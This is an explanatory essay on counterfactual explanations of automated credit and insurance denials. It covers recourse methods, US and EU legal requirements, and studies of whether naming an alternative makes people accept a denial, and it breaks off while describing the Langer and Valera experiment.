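# Whether People Accept an Automated Denial When Told What They Could Have Done Differently

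## What does it mean to explain a denial by what would have changed it?

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision is a statement of what would have had to be different about a person for the decision to go the other way. For example, a bank might tell a rejected borrower that a slightly higher income would have been enough. Banks, insurers and employers now leave many such decisions wholly or partly to computer models, which predict from past cases whether an applicant will repay, crash or do well in a job. ("Applicant" here means anyone the system decides about, whether or not they filled in a form.) The models are often too complicated for anyone to explain in full, and their owners often prefer to keep them secret. A counterfactual explanation avoids much of this difficulty, because the organisation only has to report which change in the applicant's data would have produced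 a yes. Lawyers and computer scientists began to promote the idea for automated decisions in 2017. Since then, researchers have tested how people react to it, and philosophers have argued about whether it helps applicants.

### One refusal, four explanations

In 2018 Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, in *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’*, asked people in the UK to judge a series of invented decisions. One concerns Sarah, whose car insurer sets a separate price for each driver. She is 35, has driven for 17 years and has had one accident, which was not her fault. A sensor in her car records that she drives about 800 miles a month, a fifth of it at night, and breaks the speed limit roughly once every two months. The insurer's model uses data on thousands of other drivers to predict how likely she is to have an accident and make a claim, and it does not put her in the cheapest price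 tier. This denial is mild, because Sarah keeps her insurance and only misses the best price.

The researchers wrote four explanations for the decision. One lists facts about Sarah, with plus or minus signs showing how much each raised or lowered her predicted chance of an accident. Her age and driving experience get three minuses each, so they count heavily in her favour; her night trips get two pluses and her mileage one. Another gives figures for groups Sarah belongs to, such as the 29% of female drivers, 31% of drivers in their thirties, and 15% of drivers with one accident that was not their fault who qualified for the cheapest tier. A third describes an earlier customer, Claire, who was 38, drove 850 miles a month, made a quarter of her trips at night, and had an accident in the following year. The fourth lists two changes, either of which would have put Sarah in the cheapest tier: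 doing 10% or less of her driving at night, or driving 700 miles a month or less.

All four explanations could be true of the same decision. The plus and minus signs show Sarah which way each fact pushed the decision, but not how close she came. The group figures show that most people in each group also missed the cheapest tier, but not what set the others apart. Sarah could respond to Claire's story by pointing out that she is not Claire. Only the explanation with the thresholds shows that halving her night driving or cutting her mileage by an eighth would have got her the cheapest tier. But it leaves out her age, her accident and her speeding, and it doesn't explain why an insurer should care about driving at night.

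Binns and colleagues call this last type a sensitivity-based explanation, but most other writers call it a counterfactual explanation. A feature is an item of data that the system uses about a person, such as age or monthly mileage. Building a counterfactual explanation means changing the values of one or more features, keeping the rest the same, and checking whether the decision changes. The named alternative is the course of action that the explanation points to, which here is driving less at night or driving less altogether.

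### The 2017 proposal and its three aims

The case for explaining automated decisions this way comes mainly from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They wrote during a dispute over whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation. In their view, it gives no binding right. They also thought the dispute rested on the mistaken assumption that an explanation has to describe the algorithm's inner logic, which in a modern system can mean millions of interconnected variables. They proposed describing only how the decision depends on facts outside the system. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused the loan because the applicant earned £30,000 a year, and that it would have offered the loan at £45,000.

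In general form:

> The system gave score *p* because the variables *V* had the values (*v*₁, *v*₂, …). If those values had been (*v*₁′, *v*₂′, …) and every other variable had stayed the same, the system would have given score *p*′.

Ideally the new values differ from the old ones as little as possible. Wachter and colleagues draw on the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed "if it had been" sentences by asking what holds in the closest possible world where the "if" part is true, meaning the one most like the actual world. The applicant earning £30,000 might also have got the loan if they had earned £200,000, but that world is much less like the actual one. Philosophers have never agreed on how to measure closeness, and Wachter and colleagues leave the choice open. They add that several different alternatives will often help an applicant more than the single nearest one.

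The other half of the idea comes from the theory of knowledge, where Robert Nozick and others argued that a person who knows something would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this test to explanation. A fact *q* explains a conclusion *p* to the extent that the person or system would not have arrived at *p* if *q* had been false. The test does not require *q* to have any real bearing on *p*. Their example is someone who thinks a person is trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief, even though it is a bad reason for it. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation can be accurate even when the model it describes is unreasonable.

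Wachter and colleagues gave explanations three aims: to help people understand why the system reached its decision, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what to change to get a different result in future. They did not list acceptance as an aim, but early on they called trust essential for the "societal acceptance" of algorithmic decisions, and they ended with the hope that counterfactual explanations might increase public acceptance.

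Contestation means challenging a past decision as wrong or unfair. A borrower who learns that they were denied a loan because of low income can check the income figure and object if the bank has it wrong. This helps because a lender may hold thousands of records about a person, and the GDPR does not oblige it to point out which ones affected the decision. It helps less when an applicant objects to the rule rather than the data. Wachter and colleagues concede that counterfactual explanations do not supply the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for bias.

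The aim of changing the result suits cases where the data are correct or a challenge would cost too much. The applicant lets the old decision stand, earns more, and applies again. Computer scientists call the ability to do this recourse. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) defined it as a person's ability to change a fixed model's decision by altering actionable features. The word is an unfortunate choice because in ordinary English people who have recourse can complain, appeal or sue, which are all forms of contestation. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) object that the technical usage may make these explanations seem more ethically credible than they are.

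A feature is actionable if the applicant can change it. Income counts as actionable and age does not, and some features can change in only one direction, since a person can gain a doctorate but cannot lose one. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, take the word to mean also that the feature should be relevant to the decision. They class it as manipulation if someone legally changes their name to Jared because a hiring tool happens to favour that name, even though the change might work. A change to a technically actionable feature may also be unrealistic. Ustun and colleagues warn that a model could technically offer everyone recourse while requiring some people to raise their income from $50,000 to $1 million. Perceived actionability, which is what applicants themselves believe they could do, may be different again.

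Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think an explanation can serve some of the three aims and not others. They imagine a 65-year-old who is refused a loan. The applicant would have got it with five to ten more years until retirement, or with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income a year. Suppose age weighed most in the decision. Then the statement about retirement explains the refusal and may also give the applicant something to contest, but nobody can act on it. The statement about debt and income gives the applicant something to act on but leaves out the main reason for the refusal.

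Ustun and colleagues say that the actions their method finds do not reflect the principal reasons for a prediction. In *From Explanation to Recommendation* (2022), Sullivan and Verreault-Julien therefore treat recourse as a problem of recommendation rather than explanation. That seems right for the 65-year-old but less obviously right for Sarah, whose night driving was both the biggest mark against her and something she may be able to change. Whether advice also explains the denial depends on the case, and an applicant who sees only the advice cannot tell whether it does.

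### Understanding, agreeing, deserving, and the right to decide

Suppose Sarah reads that her night driving kept her out of the cheapest tier. She may fully understand this and still disagree, because she thinks insurers should look at how people drive, not when. Or she may agree with the decision, because an insurer has to price risk somehow, but not think she deserves to pay more. Even if she thinks the outcome is undeserved, she may believe that the insurer was entitled to set the price and did so properly. This belief is perceived legitimacy, and it can be mistaken.

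Binns and colleagues measured some of these reactions separately. After each case, participants rated five statements on a five-point scale: that they agreed with the decision, that they understood the process, that the factors were appropriate, that the process was fair, and that the person deserved the outcome. The researchers added the statement about agreement after noticing in early trials that people treated the other statements as roundabout ways of asking whether they agreed. They put it first so that people could answer that question before rating the others.

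The remaining statements come from the psychology of perceived justice, a field that grew up around human decisions in courts and workplaces. One of its old findings is that people can lose by a decision and still think it just. Researchers in the field distinguish several things a person might be judging:

- Informational justice concerns the explanation. Is it candid and thorough, and does it fit the individual?
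- Procedural justice concerns the process and the logic behind the decision.
- Distributive justice concerns the outcome, and whether people get what is equitable or what they deserve.

Binns and colleagues used the rating of understanding for informational justice, the ratings of appropriate factors and fair process for procedural justice, and the rating of desert for distributive justice. They left out a further kind, interactional justice, which is about dignity and respect, because people in the trials found the questions hard to apply to a computer. (One participant later called the system "rude" anyway.)

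These measures are rougher than the concepts. People can easily understand a curt or misleading explanation, so a high score for understanding does not show that they found it candid. A person deserves an outcome because of something about them or their conduct, which philosophers call the desert basis. The statement about desert is about whether the individual deserved the outcome "given their circumstances or behaviour", which combines two different bases. Someone who thinks Sarah deserves a higher price because she chose to drive at night would tick the same box as someone who thinks she deserves it merely because she drives at night. None of the five statements covers legitimacy.

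Participants distinguished between these reactions when they talked through the cases aloud. One said a decision was not "fair at all really" but was understandable from the business's point of view. Another agreed that a man deserved his outcome given the model's assessment of his behaviour, but added that "whether he actually deserved this outcome remains to be seen". So when a study reports that people accepted a denial, readers need to know what the researchers asked them. Acceptance is an applicant's or onlooker's willingness to endorse the denial, and studies measure it in different ways.

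### "If you had" and "if you do"

Sarah's insurer could state the same threshold in two ways. It could write that she would have qualified if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night, or that she will qualify if she does no more than 10% of it at night from now on. Psychologists call the second version prefactual. Epstude, Scholl and Roese (2016), in *Prefactual thoughts*, describe it as involving a belief that an action, if taken, is very likely to bring about the outcome.

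The difference may not matter much for understanding a system. Dai and colleagues compared the two versions in *Counterfactual Explanations for Prediction and Diagnosis in XAI* (2022; XAI means explainable AI). Their 243 participants used a simulated tool for predicting grass growth on dairy farms or did a similar task about an alien planet, and both types of explanation improved their judgements equally. But the participants were not being asked to accept a denial of their own.

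The two versions do differ in what makes them true. Anyone with a copy of the model can check the backward-looking version by entering 10% where the record shows 20%. The forward-looking version is a prediction, and it can fail even if the applicant does everything it recommends. The insurer may replace the model. A borrower may raise her income by changing career, and the new career may count against her elsewhere in the model. Wachter and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that an organisation could freeze the model for each applicant, or promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms in time. Without a commitment like these, the advice depends on the assumption that what would have worked in the past will work now, which *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) states in a footnote.

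Karimi and colleagues also separate two questions, using the example of a software engineer who is denied a mortgage. She might ask what profile would have led to the loan, or what actions would have led her to develop that profile. A counterfactual explanation in the original sense addresses only the first question, with a statement about data. To conclude from it that Sarah has only herself to blame, one must also assume that she could have driven less at night, that she had some way of knowing it mattered, and that it was reasonable to expect it of her. If she works night shifts in a hospital, the insurer's explanation is just as accurate, but all three assumptions are doubtful.

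The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, also distinguishes looking forward from looking back. People look forward when they use their knowledge of the rules to plan, and look back when they hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. "If you had earned more" is also backward-looking, but it concerns the applicant's conduct rather than the bank's. Vredenburgh also cites the widely held view that punishment is legitimate only if people had the opportunity to avoid it by following the rules. A higher premium is not a punishment, but Sarah hears about the 10% line only after it has cost her money, which makes it harder to hold the night driving against her.

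The forward-looking version tells Sarah how to reach the cheapest tier next year without implying that she deserved to miss it this year. In practice the two versions are easy to confuse, because an insurer can use the same sentence about night driving to describe her record, advise her or reproach her, without having to say which it means.

That leaves two questions. The first is whether applicants and onlookers accept a denial more readily when someone names an alternative, and which alternatives have that effect. The second is what they should accept. Sarah would have paid less if she had driven less at night, but it is an open question whether she therefore deserves the higher price.

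## How is an alternative found, and do real denial notices name one?

Binns and colleagues made up Sarah's insurer, so they could write down two thresholds that would have changed its decision. A real lender has to search for them. Its model may use dozens of features, and many combinations of changes would turn a refusal into an approval, but the applicant couldn't make most of them. The usual approach is therefore to look for the easiest action that the applicant can take and that would reverse the decision.

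### The cheapest action that works

Ustun and colleagues write this search as an optimisation problem:

> Choose the action *a* in *A*(*x*) with the lowest cost(*a*; *x*) such that *f*(*x* + *a*) = approval.

Here *x* stands for the applicant's features, *a* for the changes to them, and *f* for the lender's model. The feasible set *A*(*x*) contains every change that someone with those features could make.

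Suppose a lender scores applicants by doubling their income and adding their savings, both in thousands of dollars, and approves loans for scores of at least 100. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 10 scores 90, so the lender refuses. The applicant could gain the missing 10 points with 5 more in income, 10 more in savings, or a mixture such as 3 more in income and 4 more in savings.

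The cost function measures how hard each change is. If an extra thousand of income takes as much effort as an extra thousand of savings, the easiest option is to raise income by 5 thousand. If the extra income is more than twice as hard to get, saving 10 thousand is easier. The lender's model can't be used to measure this effort, because it contains only the weight of income in the decision, which is unrelated to how hard income is to raise.

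Researchers mostly estimate how hard a change is from how much the feature varies across the population. Wachter and colleagues divided each change by the typical spread of that feature. Ustun and colleagues use percentiles instead. One of their measures takes the largest percentile shift in an action, so a value of 0.25 means that the applicant must overtake a quarter of the population on at least one feature. Another treats progress near the top as harder, so moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income counts as about six and a half times as hard as moving from the 50th to the 55th. Experiments would have to test whether applicants agree with these numbers. The survey by Karimi and colleagues gives one reason to doubt that they would. Distance is the same in both directions, even though spending $500 is easier than saving it.

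Drawing up the feasible set takes more than separating features a person can change, like income, from those they can't, like age. In the same survey, a credit score falls in between because it changes only as a result of something else, such as regular repayments. Other changes depend on the person's circumstances. For example, someone on a temporary visa cannot apply for credit.

Many methods also add a plausibility constraint, which requires the new profile to look like one a real person might have. Under the lender's rule, someone with an income of 5 and savings of 90 would also score 100. But the lender's records may include hardly anyone like that, and models are less dependable about people unlike those in their data. A plausible profile can still be impossible for the person to reach. Karimi and colleagues imagine a Middle Eastern PhD student who is denied a US visa to attend a conference.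 Many students with the same record but a different birthplace get visas, so the alternative profile is realistic, but the student can't change where they were born.

If the applicant cannot raise their income and can save only 5 more, the best score they can reach is 80 + 15 = 95, so no recourse exists. Ustun and colleagues can prove this for any linear model, meaning one that adds up weighted features as this lender does. They divide each feature's range into steps and give the problem to standard optimisation software. In their experiments, the software took less than a tenth of a second to return either the easiest action or a proof that there was none. Methods that search by trial and error cannot prove that no action exists, because they may have failed to find one.

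The proof depends on the limits someone set. Ustun and colleagues prefer loose limits to avoid wrongly declaring a case hopeless, and they expect any absurd recommendations that result to be recognizable by how hard they would be to follow.

### Lists of workable changes

A single recommendation may suit the average applicant and not the one who receives it. Ustun and colleagues therefore produce a list, which they call a flipset. The software finds the cheapest action, rules out that combination of features, and searches again. For the applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 10, working in whole thousands and counting every thousand as equally hard, the list has three rows:

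| What changes | Income | Savings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | 40 → 45 | 10 | 5 |
| Savings only | 40 | 10 → 20 | 10 |
| Both | 40 → 44 | 10 → 12 | 6 |

Ustun and colleagues suggest that lenders include such a list in the notice they send to refused applicants. In one of their demonstrations, a person refused by a credit card model could get approval by raising their latest payment from nothing to $790, or by having four months with a zero balance instead of one. For a 28-year-old in another dataset, one of the listed changes was to go from having no payments 60 to 89 days late to having one. This accurately describes the model's behavior, but it is bad advice that no lender would want to include in a notice.

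A lender can run the same search for everyone a model rejects to check how many of them could change something to get approved. Ustun and colleagues did this with data on 30,000 credit card customers. They trained several versions of a model, varying how strongly the training method favoured using fewer features. The versions were about equally accurate, but some gave everyone recourse and others did not. The median difficulty of the required changes also varied, from 0.20 to 0.39 on the study's measure. They traced the missing recourse to a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan, which nobody can undo. A lender could replace it with one that records only recent defaults. In another test, they left people under 35 out of the training data. The median young adult then had to move some feature by 66 percentiles to get approved, compared with 14 when the data included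 them.

So an applicant's alternatives depend partly on decisions made by the people who built the model, and the lender could often have chosen differently.

### Changes that cause other changes

The recommendation to raise income by 5 assumes that savings stay at 10. If the applicant saves half of any extra income, 4 is enough. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, build this kind of dependence into the search. They use a structural causal model, which is a set of equations for how each feature depends on other features and on background factors. Here the equation would be savings = ½ × income + *u*, where *u* covers everything else that affects this person's savings. The calculation then has three steps:

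1. Work out *u* from the applicant's present situation. Half of 40 is 20 and savings are 10, so *u* is −10.
2. Set income to its new value, 44.
3. Recalculate savings, which come to 22 − 10 = 12.

The new score is 88 + 12 = 100, and the applicant ends up exactly where the third row of the list would have put them. In the list, that row involved two separate efforts with a cost of 6. In the causal version, the applicant only has to raise their income, at a cost of 4, and their savings rise as a result.

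Karimi and colleagues work through a similar case with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. When they ignored the link between the two, the advice that took the least effort was to add $5,000 to the balance. When they assumed that people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise was enough, and by their measure it took about half the effort. They also tried the method on German credit records. For a 32-year-old man, the older kind of search recommended waiting six years, while the causal search, which accounts for such links, recommended waiting one year and asking for $800 less. Across 50 rejected applicants, the older recommendations took on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another.

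Dependencies between features can also make a recommendation fail. If the better-paid job is in another city and moving there reduces the applicant's savings by 3, an income of 45 gives a score of only 97. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing the listed features guarantees approval, in general, only if no other feature depends on them. They also prove that, if the causal model is correct, the causal action requiring the least effort never takes more effort than one taken directly from a counterfactual explanation.

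The proofs need complete equations and no hidden common causes, conditions that lenders can rarely meet. In the German example, the researchers got their equations by fitting straight lines to four features. Even a good equation for savings describes a general tendency and can be wrong about an individual. It might predict that an applicant will save half of their next raise when all of it will go to rent arrears.

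### What the applicant rules out

Some applicants cannot earn more, but a method that excludes only things like age and birthplace will still recommend a raise, because people in general can change their income. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) propose letting applicants mark some features as off limits before the search starts, which the researchers call hard constraints. Applicants can also rank or score the other features by difficulty. These soft constraints make the search favor easier changes without ruling out harder ones.

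Budde and colleagues then tested recommendations on artificial loan data in which people could in principle change their income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. For each simulated applicant, they randomly chose which of these four the applicant could actually change. They counted a recommendation as valid if it flipped the decision, and as plausible if the new profile was at least as likely as the old one, given the data. They compared an exact search, which used the true causal equations and never recommended an implausible profile, with a much faster neural network.

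| Features the applicant can change | Exact search: valid | Neural network: valid | Neural network: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

When only one feature could be changed, the exact search could help barely a fifth of applicants. The network still flipped most decisions, but mainly by recommending profiles that were less typical than the applicants' original ones. The average size of the recommended changes rose only slightly, but that average includes only recommendations that worked, so it leaves out everyone for whom the search found nothing.

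Soft constraints, where people only ranked the four features, worsened the results less. The exact search still found valid recommendations for 95.9% of people. The share whose recommendation involved changing their least preferred feature fell from 61% to between 39% and 49%, depending on how steeply the penalty for changing a feature rose with its ranking. For the network, this share fell from 85% to 4% or less, but the share of plausible recommendations also fell, from 88.6% to between 53% and 63%.

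The numbers fell because the questions exposed constraints that applicants already had, such as being unable to raise their income. The 95.9% was therefore too high. It is hard to say by how much, because Budde and colleagues had no data on real preferences. Real constraints are unlikely to be random, since someone who cannot work more hours may well be unable to save more either.

### What these methods take for granted

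*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies four assumptions that must hold for such explanations to be useful.

The first assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. But a person can earn more by changing jobs, asking for a raise or working longer hours. A new job resets their length of employment, which the lender may also count, so they could reach the income named in the explanation and still be denied. If they stay and wait for a raise, their length of employment grows too, and a smaller raise might be enough. Suppose someone needs either $5,000 more in income or six more months in the job. If getting the raise would take six months of gruelling work, they might as well wait.

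Methods of this kind also assume that the data can be used to compare changes in different features. Suppose two lenders use the same approval rule and the scaling that Wachter and colleagues proposed, and both would approve an applicant who either earned 5 more or saved 10 more. Among the first lender's customers, incomes typically differ from the median by 10 and savings by 25. The income change counts as 5/10 = 0.5 and the savings change as 10/25 = 0.4, so this lender advises the applicant to save more. Among the second lender's customers, incomes vary by the same amount, but savings typically differ from the median by only 10. The savings change counts as 10/10 = 1.0, and this difference between the lenders' customers leads the second lender to advise the same applicant to earn more.

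Another assumption is that the features matter only for this one decision. An applicant who is about to move to a job with better health insurance would be unwise to stay in their current job just to get a loan. But a higher income improves a person's life in many ways, so it may be worth pursuing even when the search ranks it as a difficult change.

Finally, the methods assume that the model is stable, that progress in the recommended direction always helps, and that the answer is simply yes or no. Wachter and colleagues suggested a binding promise because the model can change. Progress can hurt an applicant if, for example, the model favours people with two to four years in their job over those with five. And most loans come with an interest rate, so the answer is more than a yes or no. An applicant may learn how to qualify for an expensive loan and never find out that they could have qualified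 for a cheaper one.

A lender could fix some of these problems if it knew more about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox because the lender would have to intrude on people's lives to respect their choices. The questions Budde and colleagues propose are less intrusive, since an applicant can rule out raising their income without explaining that they are ill.

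The lender's power over the explanation is harder to remove. The lender decides which alternatives to show and may prefer the one that leads to the most profitable interest rate. Longer lists would limit that power, but they also reveal the model. In the example above, an applicant who knows that the rule is linear and uses only income and savings can work out the whole rule from the first two rows of the table. Lenders who consider their models trade secrets have a reason to name as few alternatives as possible.

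### Reasons without alternatives

Neither American nor European law requires a lender to name an alternative. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, sets out the details in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant of their right to receive them. The CFPB's sample forms include one that states this right instead of the reasons.

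A lender cannot explain a denial only by citing its internal standards or by saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the regulation to its members on this point. Under the CFPB's commentary, the lender must disclose the principal reasons, and they must be factors that it actually used. This includes a factor whose connection with repaying a loan is unclear, such as the age of the applicant's car. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". The regulation sets no fixed number of reasons, though the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

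One method in the commentary for choosing the reasons is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed, and pick the factors on which the applicant's score falls furthest below their average. Suppose that at the lender in the example, these people had an average income of 42, worth 84 points, and average savings of 17, worth 17 points. The refused applicant got 80 points for income and 10 for savings. They were 4 points short on income and 7 short on savings, so the main reason for the refusal is savings, even though the smallest change that would have led to approval was raising income by 5. If the lender just writes "savings", the applicant doesn't learn how much more they would need.

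A few of the standard reasons suggest an alternative. Barocas and colleagues note that the regulation's sample form includes "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", from which an applicant could guess that a smaller loan might have worked. Others, such as "bankruptcy", give the applicant nothing to act on.

Barocas and colleagues think principal reasons serve a different purpose from counterfactual explanations, one closer to justifying the decision. An applicant like the 65-year-old, who is told only about debt and income when age weighed most, might believe they controlled the result when they mostly did not.

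### How often the reasons lead anywhere

Many lenders choose the reasons they give for a denial with software that scores how much each feature contributed to a prediction. SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, tested whether changing the features these methods pick out would get people approved.

Their responsiveness score is the share of possible changes to one feature that would flip the decision. In their example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. Having two loans or none would lead to approval, but having one would not, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always works, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot change it. The calculation allows for knock-on effects, such as the applicant getting older while building a longer account history.

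Cheon and colleagues trained models on three public credit datasets. On one of them, which covers 5,842 people with home equity credit lines, a simple linear model rejected 56.1% of applicants. Of those it rejected:

- 41.0% could get approval by changing one feature
- 36.8% would have to change two or more at once
- 22.2% could not get approval whatever they changed.

The last figure varied widely. It was 53.1% with a more complex model on the same data and 0.2% with another model on a different dataset. These figures are all best cases because the researchers excluded only changes that are impossible for everyone.

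They then listed the four highest-scoring features for each rejected applicant, as a lender might in a notice. With the linear model on the home equity data, 77.3% of the lists from SHAP and 92.7% of those from LIME contained no feature that would have led to approval if changed alone. Some of the failure was unavoidable, since no single change would have worked for 59% of the rejected applicants. For the other 41%, SHAP's list included such a change in a little over half of cases, and LIME's in fewer than one in five. Leaving out features that nobody can change helped only slightly.

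Knowing which feature could flip the decision is not much use without knowing which way to change it and by how much. In one of the models, a person using 99% of their available credit would get approval by cutting this to 66%, but not to 55%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of $4,100, could get approval only by earning at least $581 less. Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic that a real credit model would learn, or be allowed to learn, that less income is better. They may still be right about lenders, since this model was trained for research, but the example shows that ordinary training methods can produce such a rule if nobody checks.

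Cheon and colleagues propose that lenders highlight only the features that applicants could change to get a different result. If an applicant has no such features, the lender would withhold the explanation and alert developers or regulators. Regulation B would not allow an American lender to do only this, because a lender may not omit a principal reason just because the applicant can do nothing about it. Adding a list of workable changes to the reasons, as Ustun and colleagues suggest, would avoid the conflict.

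### Recent changes in American law

The CFPB withdrew two circulars on denial notices on May 12, 2025, including one about decisions based on complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The law firm Krieg DeVault summarises the CFPB's earlier position as saying that lenders cannot excuse themselves by claiming their technology is too complicated to understand. The withdrawal did not change the regulation, and a lender that cannot tell why its model refused someone will still have trouble disclosing the actual reasons.

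The CFPB also amended Regulation B itself, effective July 21, 2026. According to its summary, the changes concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes, not the duty to give reasons. One of the changes may still make the reasons less useful. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) reports that under the new rule, the Act no longer covers disparate impact, meaning harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral. On this reading of the Act, an applicant who learns from a notice that a neutral-looking factor counted against them has less to gain from showing that it mostly hurts such a group.

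### The right to an explanation in Europe

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues had argued in 2017 that it gave no such binding right. In the case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, which the Court read as an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or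 the court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

The Court also suggested that a national court could find it sufficient for the company to tell the person the extent to which different data would have changed the result. This is very nearly a counterfactual explanation. But the Court did not make it compulsory or require that the different data be anything the person could bring about, so "You would have qualified if you were 40" might pass. The right covers only automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and people have to ask for the information.

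Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right for people seriously affected by a decision made with a high-risk system, even if the decision is not fully automated. They can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. "Main elements" sounds more like principal reasons than an alternative. The systems that the Act classes as high-risk include those for credit scoring, hiring, and pricing life and health insurance, but not car insurance like Sarah's. The right was originally due to begin on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for these systems until December 2027 at the latest. The date from which applicants can use the right depends on the outcome of that proposal.

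## Do people accept a denial more readily when told what would have changed it?

The claim that people accept a denial more readily when told what would have changed it goes back to interviews in 2018. Binns and colleagues invited 19 people to a lab in a small British city and showed each of them 15 decisions, all of which had gone against the person concerned. The cases covered loans, car insurance like Sarah's, promotions at work, passengers losing their seats on overbooked flights, and banks freezing accounts on suspicion of money laundering. Each case came with one of the four explanations or none. Participants thought aloud while rating the decisions.

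The researchers call one theme in the transcripts actionability. Some participants were happy to endorse a refusal if they could see something reasonable the person could have done to avoid it. In one case, a lender refused a man a £5,000 loan and told him that £2,000 more in income, or a smaller request, would have been enough. One participant approved, saying "reject him, but give him alternatives". Another said of a driver with a bad record, "you had a lot of accidents so you deserve it", but made an exception if the accidents were all down to bad luck.

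The same reasoning made other refusals seem less deserved. One participant couldn't see what a woman might have done differently and so "somewhat" disagreed that she deserved the result. Another objected that "You don't choose where you're born, you don't choose your gender." Participants also thought the outcome undeserved when the suggested action seemed unrealistic. So an explanation could make a refusal seem more or less deserved, depending on whether it showed something the person could have done to avoid it.

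One participant reacted badly to exact figures. She asked "why is it so specific?", decided that the computer must be using arbitrary cut-offs, and called it "mean".

Interviews like these are good at bringing out people's reasons, but they can't show how common those reasons are or whether anyone would have judged the same refusal differently without the explanation. The participants were also an unusual group. Their average age was 29, and 15 of the 19 had at least a bachelor's degree.

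### One explanation or four

Binns and colleagues followed the interviews with two online experiments. In the larger one, 325 people in the UK rated 12 cases each. The researchers divided them into five groups of 65. Four of the groups saw one style of explanation all the way through, and the fifth saw none. (The overbooked flights had gone by this stage, because nearly everyone in the lab had thought those decisions very unfair.)

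The style of explanation made little difference. It significantly affected whether people thought the process was fair, but only for loans (F(3, 258) = 2.71, p = 0.046), and whether they thought the factors were appropriate (F(3, 258) = 5.35, p = 0.001). Going by these F values, style accounted for about 3% of the variation in the fairness ratings and 6% in the ratings of the factors. It did not significantly affect whether people thought the person deserved the outcome.

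The other experiment had 65 participants, who saw all four styles side by side. They read about one person whom four lenders, or four insurers, had turned down, each with its own explanation. Now the style mattered more:

| Rating | Loans, F(3, 260) | Insurance, F(3, 260) |
|---|---|---|
| Fair process | 7.52 (p < 0.001) | 4.5 (p = 0.004) |
| Appropriate factors | 3.31 (p = 0.02) | 6.44 (p = 0.0003) |
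| Deserved outcome | 7.31 (p = 0.0001) | not significant |

Most of this came from people's dislike of case-based explanations, like the one that told Sarah about Claire's accident. Case-based explanations did consistently worse than sensitivity-based ones and sometimes worse than the others. Binns and colleagues report no consistent advantage for sensitivity-based explanations over plus and minus signs or group figures. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against justifying a denial with a stranger's case than for telling people what would have changed the decision.

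The researchers suggest that the differences fade when people see only one style because participants get used to the format and turn their attention to the case. People may also have firm views about whether an insurer should consider age or night driving at all, and rewording the explanation doesn't change those views. Most applicants get one letter about one decision, but someone shopping around for a mortgage might well collect several, so the side-by-side result is also relevant outside the lab.

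A more awkward gap is that these tests compared the four explanation styles only with each other and left out the group that got no explanation. The 3 in F(3, 258) is one less than the number of groups compared, so only four groups were included. Without the no-explanation group, the tests can't show whether people accept a denial more readily when told what would have changed it than when told nothing.

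Binns and colleagues also found that people who thought a process was fair tended to think the outcome was deserved. The correlation was 0.69, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. An earlier review of 45 studies, mostly of decisions in organisations and other institutions, found a correlation of 0.48. A correlation can't establish that making a lender's process look fairer would lead applicants to feel they deserved the outcome. Someone who dislikes the outcome may rate the process lower because of it, or a general feeling of approval may raise both ratings, especially when the two statements appear one after the other on the same short form. Even understanding the process correlated with thinking the outcome deserved, at 0.36, which the researchers hadn't expected.

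### Five banks and five letters

Langer and Valera tested this more directly in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions* (2024). They asked 138 participants to imagine that they wanted to buy a house and had been turned down by five banks, all of which used AI to decide. Participants read the five rejection letters in random order and rated each bank after reading its letter.

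The letters were identical except for the explanation:

- One bank gave no reason.
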